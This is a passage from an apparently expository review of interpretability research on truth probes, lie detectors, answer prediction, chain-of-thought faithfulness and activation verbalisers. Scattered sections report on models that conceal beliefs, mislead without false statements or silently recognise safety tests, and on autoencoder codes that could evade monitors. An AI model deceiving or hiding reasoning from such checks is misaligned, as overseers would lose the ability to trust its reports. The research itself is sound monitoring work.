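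The truth direction also depends on the wording around a statement. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question, though it sometimes improved transfer between tasks. Poulis and colleagues tested only the last token in models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, so truth might be easier to find at other tokens or in larger models.

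Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) mainly used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They built sets of true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others but failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

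To test the first kind, sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model an exam question, then asked it again after introducing a user who claimed expertise and gave an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But a model that defers to an expert may have changed its assessment, in which case an accurate readout of its beliefs would find no lie. The probes' failure is therefore ambiguous, although training the model as a chat assistant widened the gap. Probes trained on the other types of lying had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy before that training and 0.62 after it.

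For the second kind, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A false statement then complied with the request, and Ying and colleagues labeled true statements as lies. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, which they present as evidence for a truth direction shared by all domains. The name "truth direction" is somewhat misleading, because a direction that correctly classifies both this dataset and the others can't mark literal truth. It may mark something closer to meeting the user's expectations.

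Two steering studies give evidence on whether models use such directions. In 2023, Li, Patel and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention. They trained a probe on each attention head, picked the heads whose probes were most accurate on separate data, and shifted those heads' outputs along the truthful directions while the model generated its answer. Ying and colleagues count this among the methods that make models more truthful. In their own experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, they added different directions and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, over 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by about 5%. The shared direction lowered the difference by 0.07. The edits had almost no effect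 where the wrong answer was initially more likely, so they mostly strengthened answers that were already correct.

Role-play makes it harder to say what a truth probe should return. A model playing a conspiracy theorist writes false claims that the character believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 such responses from three models and tested eight existing probes on them. Many failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona. This comparison is stricter because detecting that the model is playing a part doesn't help the probe tell the answers apart. Farquhar and colleagues raised the same problem with their Alice example, and here it appears in probes trained with labels.

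In the widest test of current methods, *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) applied four lie detectors to 31 openly available models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt had induced the models to lie, every detector worked better on the more capable ones. The detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to conceal a belief, and Cooney concludes that none of the methods can support confident claims about what a model believes. The scale matters because the experiments by Poulis, Ying and their colleagues used models from 2024.

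Even a perfect truth direction would miss some deception, because a probe for falsehood has nothing to detect in a statement that is true but misleading. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some openly available models could reliably mislead without stating a falsehood.

### Recalling a subject and getting it right

A probe that separates a model's correct answers from its errors may be detecting how the model produced each answer rather than whether it is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, using 12,293 factual prompts with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. A model asked where a little-known person was born may name a city almost at random. If asked where Barack Obama was born, it may answer "Chicago" because it strongly associates him with that city. Both answers are wrong,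 but only the second comes from something the model has learned about the person.

To separate the two cases, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name to the later tokens and measured how much the next-token distribution changed. They used the average change for correct answers as a threshold. They called wrong answers above it associated hallucinations and the rest unassociated hallucinations. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. The researchers then trained separate detectors to tell each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the detectors' AUROC.

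| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's activations | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The method in the last row uses only monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, yet it detects unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do. This suggests that much of the information a probe needs for that task is how familiar the model is with the subject. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect recall of stored knowledge rather than truth. Fine-tuning Llama to refuse questions gave a similar pattern. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, compared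 with only 33% when it was trained and tested on associated errors.

Part of the result follows from the design, because the researchers selected associated errors that depend on the subject at least as much as the average correct answer does. But other measurements support the conclusion. The activations at the subject's name were about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, and smaller for unassociated errors. The probes also did better than the output probabilities on associated errors, so some information about correctness remained. Familiarity with the subject can't explain the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found, however, because they compared answers to the same question.

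The result also shows why detecting errors and detecting beliefs are different tasks. If a model believes Obama was born in Chicago, a probe that detects its beliefs should treat that answer like a correct one. Failing to flag the error counts against a probe meant to detect errors, but it counts against a probe meant to detect beliefs only if the model also holds the right answer, "Honolulu", and the experiment didn't test whether it did.

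### When a readout amounts to a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards show what further evidence a truth direction needs. Poulis and colleagues, for example, found such a direction in layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B using simple statements about cities.

The accuracy standard requires the readout to be mostly right on matters where the model should have true beliefs, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. Someone interpreting an unknown language starts in a similar way, by assuming that a speaker is right about whether it is raining. The direction meets this standard because it separates true and false statements about cities almost perfectly. But the test has to use settled facts, for which truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe.

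Coherence requires that the readout respect logic and stay the same when a statement is reworded. This direction does well on negations and on statements that join two facts with "and". A direction trained the same way in layer 7 would have failed. A fuller test would include pairs such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Coherence cannot replace the other standards, because all of Alice's opinions, or everything that is true in a novel, may also be coherent.

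The direction doesn't meet the uniformity requirement that one decoding method work for all subjects. It doesn't carry over to longer lists of cities, even though the subject is still geography. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's definition, even a direction that only switched sign between subjects would count as a different decoding. Ying and colleagues had more favourable results, with probes that transferred between five types of truth, but their statements took fewer steps to work out.

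Use requires that the representation guide the model's output. Poulis and colleagues did not test this. The closest evidence is the steering experiment on the same model, in which single-domain directions had a small effect and the shared direction had a small effect opposite to the intended one. The direction that best meets the uniformity requirement may therefore not be one the model uses to answer questions.

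The further requirement that a belief can be wrong conflicts with judging a probe by its accuracy. A probe trained on correct labels loses accuracy whenever it reports a mistaken belief, just as the direct translator does when the people labelling the data are wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein start from true beliefs for practical reasons and hope to extend a successful method to false ones. They also note that whoever controls the training data could give a model terrible beliefs, which suggests an experiment. Researchers could train a model on text that consistently places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then apply a truth direction fitted to unrelated subjects. If the direction marks what the model takes to be true, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" should score as true, and the model should make matching mistakes, such as naming Italy as the country to visit to see the tower. Moving the activation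 towards "false" along the same direction should then correct those mistakes. If the statement scores as false while the model still names Italy, the direction marks something else, perhaps what most people would say.

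## Answers held before they are written, and abilities learned before they show

A truth probe usually reads a complete statement. Researchers have also applied probes at the end of a question, before the model writes any of its answer, to see whether the activations already contain the answer or indicate how likely the model is to answer correctly.

### Predicting success from the question alone

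Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, gave open-ended questions to six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and saved the activation at each question's last token. They graded the answers and took the difference between the average activation for questions a model got right and the average for those it got wrong. A new question's score is the projection of its activation onto this difference, the method that Marks and Tegmark used for true and false statements. The scores distinguished the two groups of questions poorly in early layers and stopped improving around the middle of the network. The researchers calculated the difference on general trivia questions and tested it on other subjects. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the same trivia questions, using only a separate model's numerical summary of each question's text. The table gives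 the AUROC for two of the six models.

| Test questions | Llama 3.1 8B, activations | Llama 3.1 8B, text only | Llama 3.3 70B, activations | Llama 3.3 70B, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.826 | 0.759 |
| Birth years | 0.722 | 0.630 | 0.708 | 0.583 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732 | 0.663 | 0.880 | 0.672 |
| Olympic medals | 0.680 | 0.623 | 0.770 | 0.568 |
| Simple sums | 0.858 | 0.528 | 0.835 | 0.449 |
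| School maths problems | 0.534 | 0.558 | 0.499 | 0.573 |

On trivia, the text classifier predicted success better than the activations did for five of the six models, so predicting success there did not require access to the model. The activations transferred better to almost every other subject. The exception was school maths problems, where they scored between 0.50 and 0.60 for all six models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual recall and mathematical reasoning rely on different internal signals. Success on a problem with several steps may also depend on steps the model has yet to take.

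Some models occasionally wrote "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer. Those questions scored even lower than the ones the models got wrong, so the direction may mark something like confidence.

### Predicting the rest of the response

A probe can also predict what the answer will be. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, had Llama 3.1 8B write an explanation before choosing a label or an option. They trained linear probes on the prompt's last token, at layer 18 of 32, to predict the choice. When a probe was confident, they used its prediction and skipped the explanation. Across 27 datasets, this cut computation by 65% on average and reduced accuracy by at most 1.4%. But the probes failed to predict whether the model would choose a wrong option. This seems to conflict with the trivia result. However, lucky guesses make success harder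 to predict on multiple-choice questions, which is why Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided that format.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained small non-linear probes on the prompt's activations to predict six properties of the whole response. The probes did better than chance on all six, including on datasets they had not been trained on.

| Property of the response | Where the probes worked best |
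|---|---|
| Length; number of reasoning steps | Middle layers |
| Animal introduced into a story; option chosen after an explanation | Later layers |
| Whether the chosen option is correct; whether the model judges a claim correctly | About equally well in all but the first few layers |

The researchers also tracked how accurately the probes predicted the animal and whether the chosen option was correct as the response progressed. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did far worse than the probes.

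Dong and colleagues call this response planning and count any clearly better-than-chance prediction as evidence of it, which is a weak standard. Anyone can tell that "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" will get a longer answer than a question about a capital city, and a probe can do the same without finding a plan. The choice of animal in a story is a better test, since the parrot that one model introduced isn't an obvious choice for a story that opens with a car named Dependable. Even then, a classifier given only the opening sentence would be a fairer baseline than chance. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the models use this information. The planned rhymes in the J-space are stronger evidence of planning, because replacing the planned word changed the line that followed.

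### A held answer or a familiar kind of question

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 chemistry questions correctly but only 20 of 100 history questions. A probe that detects only the subject would have an AUROC of 0.85, which is as good as most of the results above. It would score 0.5 on the chemistry questions alone.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) reports this kind of pattern in real datasets. In one, Llama 3 8B got nearly everything right in some domains and nearly everything wrong in others. Question format is another cue, because a guess between two options is right half the time. The paper proposes estimating how well a predictor can do from information about the question alone, then subtracting this from its full performance. By this measure, existing methods depend heavily on the question. The subtraction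 is only approximate, since a model's own uncertainty can overlap with features that any reader would notice.

Another control replaces the model's activations with those of a different model reading the same question. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Probes on another model's activations generally predicted a model's success about as well as probes on its own. One reason is that two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a signal that predicts one model's success also predicts the other's well.

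The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had a small but consistent advantage of about 5%, which grew from the early and middle layers onwards. They still had no advantage on mathematics. This is good evidence that activations contain some information about a particular model's factual knowledge. But testing only on these questions exaggerates the importance of that information, because the two models' results are always opposite, so any signal that the other model will succeed leads to a wrong prediction.

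Even information specific to one model could reflect how familiar the subject is, rather than an answer. Cheang and colleagues found that familiarity explains much of what error detectors pick up. Gekhman and colleagues ruled out this explanation by comparing several answers to the same question.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes such a comparison for models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. It first examines 412 responses that had not stated an answer within 48 tokens. A probe on the activations up to that point predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a word-based classifier given the same text. These figures are imprecise because only 45 of the answers were wrong, and a fine-tuned language model reading the text did about as well as the probe across questions. Some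 signal remained between two answers to the same question, and it must come from how each response was developing, since the question was identical.

### Reasoning written after the answer

Another way to distinguish a held answer from a property of the question is to look at the model's mistakes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no tasks. The models wrote out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before answering. A difference-of-means probe predicted the final answer from the last token before the reasoning began. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B.

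| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4 | 87.8 | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8 | 88.6 | 0.996 |
| Judging claims about sport | 77.8 | 89.0 | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4 | 89.6 | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy most. We would expect this if the model works out those answers as it writes.

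For Qwen 2.5 3B, the probe reached 0.996 on anachronisms, although the model was right only 78.8% of the time. A probe that tracked the correct answer rather than the model's would have scored about 0.79, assuming errors were equally common among "yes" and "no" answers. The probe must therefore have predicted most of the model's mistakes too. It may have detected a crude cue behind these mistakes, such as a modern-sounding word, but that cue would then be part of how the model reached its answer.

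Cox and colleagues also steered along the probe's direction, which changed answers more often than adding random vectors of the same length at right angles to it. In one case the model justified its new answer with the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the written reasons stayed correct but didn't support the conclusion. Because the researchers steered at every token of the response, including the answer, part of the effect may have come from pushing the model directly towards "yes" or "no".

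The early answer is better described as a default that later text can override. Their term, "pre-committed", seems too strong. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the answers usually didn't depend on the written reasoning. But misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model.

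Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, might behave differently. In the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried, probes had some success but steering rarely changed the answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger ones, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. They compared three ways to predict the final answer from an unfinished chain of thought:

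- an attention probe, which takes a learned weighted average of the activations so far and predicts one of four options;
- a forced answer, for which they cut the reasoning short and asked the model to choose;
- a monitor, a second language model that read the text and reported whether it had indicated an answer yet.

The easy questions came from MMLU-Redux, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, and the hard ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the easy questions, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, and the monitor matched them only later. The researchers measured the difference between two methods' gains in accuracy as the reasoning continued, so a value near zero means that further text helped both about equally.

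| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easy | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, easy | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, hard | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on easy questions performative, because the model keeps writing as if it hadn't reached an answer. The contrast with hard questions is strong for DeepSeek-R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS. The measure compares rates of improvement, so the probe could still be consistently ahead when the value is near zero.

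The monitor shows when the text reveals an answer, not when a capable reader could work one out. The researchers let it report that the text was not yet enough to predict an answer, which made it less likely to solve the question itself. Another model might answer many of the easy questions without any reasoning to read, so the gap is good evidence that much of the text was unnecessary but weaker evidence that the probe found a stored answer. One example does suggest a stored answer. On a question about Python, the probe first favoured the answer that is right for version 2 of the language. Its prediction changed at about the same point as the text, when the model identified the question as being about version 3. A probe that simply worked out the correct answer would not have made that mistake.

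In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1 to easy questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90% at the start and never fell below that. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations made up 2.0% of the steps in these responses and 4.5% in the other responses. These steps therefore tend to accompany real uncertainty, but they also occur without it. Their timing relative to changes in the probe's confidence varied between models and datasets.

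On easy questions, stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On hard questions, stopping at 80% confidence cut token use by half and also kept 97% of the original accuracy.

### Abilities that form before they show

A model can also gain an ability during training before ordinary prompts reveal it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on simple shapes while leaving out some combinations of properties. A model might see large red, large blue and small red shapes, for example, but never small blue ones. Partway through training, steering the model's internal representation of the prompt made it draw the missing combination, while the ordinary prompt for the same picture began to work only later. The model could draw the combination before it had learned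 to connect the words with it. Because the intervention supplied that connection, the result doesn't show that the whole ability was present.

In Nanda, Chan and colleagues' *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), the delay was between forming a general method and getting new answers right. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It soon memorised its training examples, but its accuracy on new ones stayed low for thousands of passes through the data and then rose suddenly, a pattern known as grokking. The finished network treated numbers as angles and added them with identities such as

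$$\cos\big(\omega(a+b)\big)=\cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b)-\sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

for a few frequencies $\omega$. The researchers then went back to earlier copies of the network and kept only the part of the computation that used these frequencies. Its performance began to improve well before accuracy on new examples did. The sudden rise came later, as training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the general method. This measure depends on knowing the finished algorithm, so it couldn't have warned anyone of the jump in advance.

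Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, looked for a similar gap in a language model with 318 million parameters, which they trained only on classical Chinese. They measured how surprising it found descriptions of historical events, using perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 31 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 31 equally likely tokens. Average perplexity was 31.3 for 92 real events and 74.7 for 92 invented ones. It was highest, at 132.8, when a real figure did something fictional, such as the poet Su Shi presenting the art of flying at the imperial examination.

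Across seven checkpoints, the model's perplexity on invented events rose from 1.21 to 1.50 times its perplexity on real ones, but it used phrases such as "not known" in about 2% to 8% of its answers to unfamiliar questions, with no upward trend. It used them more often on familiar questions, probably because officials in classical texts politely claim ignorance before giving a confident answer.

The evidence for growth during training is weak, because Chen and colleagues tracked only three real and three invented events. Even the final difference between the two groups could easily have been chance (p = 0.27). The study does show that a model can assign lower probability to false history without writing that it is unsure. Fully trained GPT-2 models with up to 1.56 billion parameters gave the same result. But because perplexity is calculated from the model's output probabilities, the study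 doesn't show knowledge that exists only in the activations.

These models are very small by current standards, and the evidence from larger ones is less direct. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, to state its confidence in words. Its stated confidence became well calibrated and stayed moderately calibrated on other kinds of questions. Lin and colleagues attributed this to representations of uncertainty that GPT-3 had before fine-tuning, but they inferred that these existed from how well the new skill generalised.

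Dong and colleagues directly compared activations before and after assistant training in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Probes could already predict the content and correctness of responses before this training, but they predicted length and the number of reasoning steps much better after it. But the two versions of each model received different prompts, so part of that improvement may come from the prompts.

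## Translating activations into sentences

Lenses return tokens, and a probe returns a value for a property the researcher chose beforehand. Sentences can also express how concepts relate and mention things nobody thought to test for. To get sentences, researchers use an activation verbaliser, a language model that receives an activation in place of a word and writes about it. The verbaliser is usually a copy of the target model, the one whose activations the researchers want to understand.

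### Putting an activation into a new prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues introduced Patchscopes in 2024, and Chen, Vondrick and Mao introduced a similar method, SelfIE, in the same year. Neither needs any training if the verbaliser is a copy of the target model. For the question about the performer of *Imagine*, the procedure might go like this:

1. Run the target model on the question and save a middle-layer activation at "Imagine".
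2. Write a second prompt with a placeholder, such as "The name of the person x is".
3. Run the copy on this prompt, replacing the activation at "x" with the saved one.
4. Let the copy continue the text.

The second prompt doesn't mention the song, so if the copy outputs "John Lennon", the saved activation must have led to that answer. The answer can also be longer than one token, unlike a lens readout.

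The untrained method, Patchscopes, is unreliable. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested it on six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 38% accuracy. But the usual test inserts the activation at each of the model's 32 layers in turn and counts a success if any output contains the answer. When they took the activation from layer 15 and inserted it at only one layer, accuracy ranged from 6% to 16% across the kinds of fact.

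### Training a decoder to answer questions

A model normally receives word vectors at its first layer, so it has no practice at reading a middle-layer activation there. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt addressed this in 2024 with LatentQA, the task of answering questions about activations. They gave the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and saved activations from the conversation. They then paired these activations with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" and an answer based on the instruction. Training adjusts the decoder's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

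$$\log p_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, H_\ell)$$

where $H_\ell$ contains the activations from layer $\ell$ at the chosen positions. The target model doesn't change. On the six kinds of fact, a decoder trained this way averaged 64%. The decoder has to be closely related to the target model, however. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral 8B to read Llama's activations, it scored no more than 20% on any kind of fact.

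In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on a wider range of tasks. These decoders, which they call activation oracles, could answer almost any question about a model's activations.

| Training task | Number of examples |
|---|---|
| Questions about the instruction behind a conversation | 64,000 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it is positive | 336,000 |
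| Predicting the words just before or after the activations | 600,000 |

The last task needs no labels, because the text itself supplies the answers.

The oracle's prompt gives the layer number, a placeholder for each activation, and the question. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each saved activation $v_i$ to the activation $h_i$ at its placeholder, scaled to the same length:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

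If the placeholder's activation is $(3,4)$, which has length 5, and the saved one is $(0,20)$, the method scales the saved one down to $(0,5)$ and adds it to get $(3,9)$. This scaling lets the oracle read vectors of very different sizes, including the difference between two models' activations. Karvonen and colleagues chose addition because replacing the placeholder's activation made activations at those positions grow as much as 100,000-fold during training.

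Their most informative test used facts that the oracle could not have learned in training. They fine-tuned target models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave each model only the words "My name is" and a name. The oracle, trained only on the original model's activations, had to answer questions about the person, such as what their favourite food was. Oracles for the openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained verbaliser. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The open models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so their oracles recovered only a small part of what the models had learned. But some of that information may not have been in the activations, since a model can process a name without retrieving the person's favourite food.

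### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

Researchers can train a decoder only on questions whose answers they know, which limits what they can teach it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this limit in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by scoring a description on how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it. A natural language autoencoder therefore has two parts, one that describes the activation and one that rebuilds it, and both start as copies of the target model.

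1. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $h$, reads $z$ and produces an activation of its own. That activation reflects reading a description rather than the original text, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, so a learned affine map converts it into the estimate $\hat h$.
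3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$. It also uses reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

This goal alone doesn't guarantee readable text, and early runs without preparation sometimes ended in gibberish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to read a passage and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end, so the descriptions start out as imitations of another model's guesses.

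They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from $\bar h$ and the average reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The summaries alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

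The descriptions helped to explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In the five transcripts the researchers examined, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language, such as Russian, well before the model wrote in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

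The reconstructor also lets researchers edit an activation by editing its description. They rewrote a description that mentioned a planned rhyme on "rabbit" so that it was about a mouse. They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. The new rhyme appeared only about half the time, even though the edit had named the word they wanted. In another test, a prompt asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model uses, because the edit didn't name the desired output. However, the model's behaviour on this prompt was sensitive to small changes.

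Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised safety and capability tests without saying so. They flagged a transcript if any of 50 descriptions of the model's activations treated the situation as a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, including seven in which the model's text never mentioned being tested, compared with 4% of ordinary coding sessions. These rates depend on how many tokens the researchers sample, so they are useful only for comparison. The method can also miss recognition that is plain in the text. It flagged fewer transcripts of the blackmail scenario than a simple reading of the model's own words did.

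### Attributes that a model does not state when asked

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal things that the model fails to report. The researchers chose three attributes that should help a model predict the next word: the native language of someone writing in English, the age group of a blogger, and the period in which a book was written. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify each attribute, using 32 wordings of the question, and gave it either the text or only descriptions of four to eight activations from the text. For almost every wording, the model was more accurate with the descriptions.

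The activations cannot contain more information than the text, so the descriptions must have made the attributes easier to identify. Bazzani and Mossing conclude that Qwen has latent knowledge of these attributes. On this view, its layers detect that a writer is a native Japanese speaker, for example, because this helps predict the writer's next mistake, but its training as an assistant never connected this knowledge to its answers.

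It is also possible that the verbaliser itself infers the writer's language. The verbaliser is a copy of Qwen with much extra training in describing texts, and the activations may preserve enough of the wording for it to do so. The text does contain clues, because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen when it read the same documents. One could test this possibility by training another copy of Qwen to write similar descriptions directly from the text. If those descriptions helped just as much, the original result would be little evidence of what Qwen's middle layers encode.

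### Knowledge that comes from the verbaliser

Every method in this section is open to the same doubt, because a verbaliser is itself a language model and its descriptions may come from its own knowledge rather than from the activation. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) lists the verbaliser's expectations about language among the likely sources of invented details. If the activation at "Imagine" encodes only the song title, the verbaliser can still use its own knowledge to answer "John Lennon" correctly, even if the target model has no information about him.

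Li and colleagues tested this by giving Llama the original text and the question without any activations. It averaged 64%, the same as the LatentQA decoder. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations and gave ordinary Llama only the reconstruction. Llama again averaged 64%. A decoder could therefore succeed on this benchmark by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge. These results don't prove that the LatentQA decoder works this way, but its score can't rule that out.

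They then designed the invented-people test that Karvonen and colleagues later adapted. In the first version, each person's attributes suited their name, and the LatentQA decoder identified the country of origin 72% of the time. Shuffling the attributes among the people reduced this to 3%, and replacing both names and attributes with made-up words reduced it to zero. The target models had learned the facts in every version, so the decoder must have reached 72% largely by inferring the country from the name.

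Finally, Li and colleagues trained the verbaliser itself on biographies with made-up names and attributes. The table shows the average accuracy over six attributes, calculated from the published figures. The probe is a logistic regression on the target model's activations.

| Models trained on the biographies | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and verbaliser | 35% | 24% | 25% |
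| Verbaliser only | 37% | 27% | – |

The verbalisers did just as well when the target model knew nothing about these people. Some of this success came from guessing, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes had many attempts per question. The probe was no more accurate than the decoder, but its score is better evidence about the target model because the probe is a logistic regression with no prior knowledge of the people.

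The 14% and 35% that Karvonen and colleagues reported partly answer this criticism, because they used shuffled attributes and an oracle that had not learned the biographies. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides another partial answer by testing verbalisers on vectors that no text had produced. These vectors combined activations as in the analogy "king − man + woman", where the expected result is "queen". For four models, 80% to 87% of descriptions mentioned the expected word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted one. Even when the activation for the third word ("woman" in this example) never produced the expected word by itself, the combination produced it in 77% to 82% of descriptions. The verbalisers therefore respond to details of the vector rather than just naming related words, although their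 own knowledge may help them complete the analogy.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift an activation oracle's scores by about ten points. A question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" also suggests an answer. An autoencoder's verbaliser receives no such hint, so a mention of Russian in its output is stronger evidence than an oracle's answer.

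### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

A second model can come close to rebuilding an activation from a description of the general topic, so a close reconstruction doesn't show that the description is accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the theme of a text were more often true than claims about details. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Deleting true claims from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to be used for checking individual claims.

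*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the two abilities separately in one publicly released autoencoder. The study used the autoencoder's reconstructor to turn a correct and an incorrect description into activations, then checked which was closer to the real activation. When the incorrect description was of an activation from a different conversation, the correct one was closer in all 320 comparisons. When the incorrect description differed only in having one claim changed to a false one, the correct one was closer 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is not clearly better than chance.

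The difference arises because the verbaliser is never trained to rule out similar but false descriptions. The result may understate the autoencoder's ability, since Denamganaï treated the verbaliser's own descriptions as correct, and they may contain mistakes. But the false claims concerned only the content of the conversation, which anyone can check by reading it. People use verbalisers mainly for claims about what a model intends or believes, which are harder to check.

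More worryingly, the two parts could develop a private code, in which false statements carry information that only the reconstructor can decode. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that this happened consistently in an artificial setting where the true content was known. There is little sign of it in the autoencoders that researchers use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and reconstruction became only slightly worse. Denamganaï also found that rewording had very little effect.

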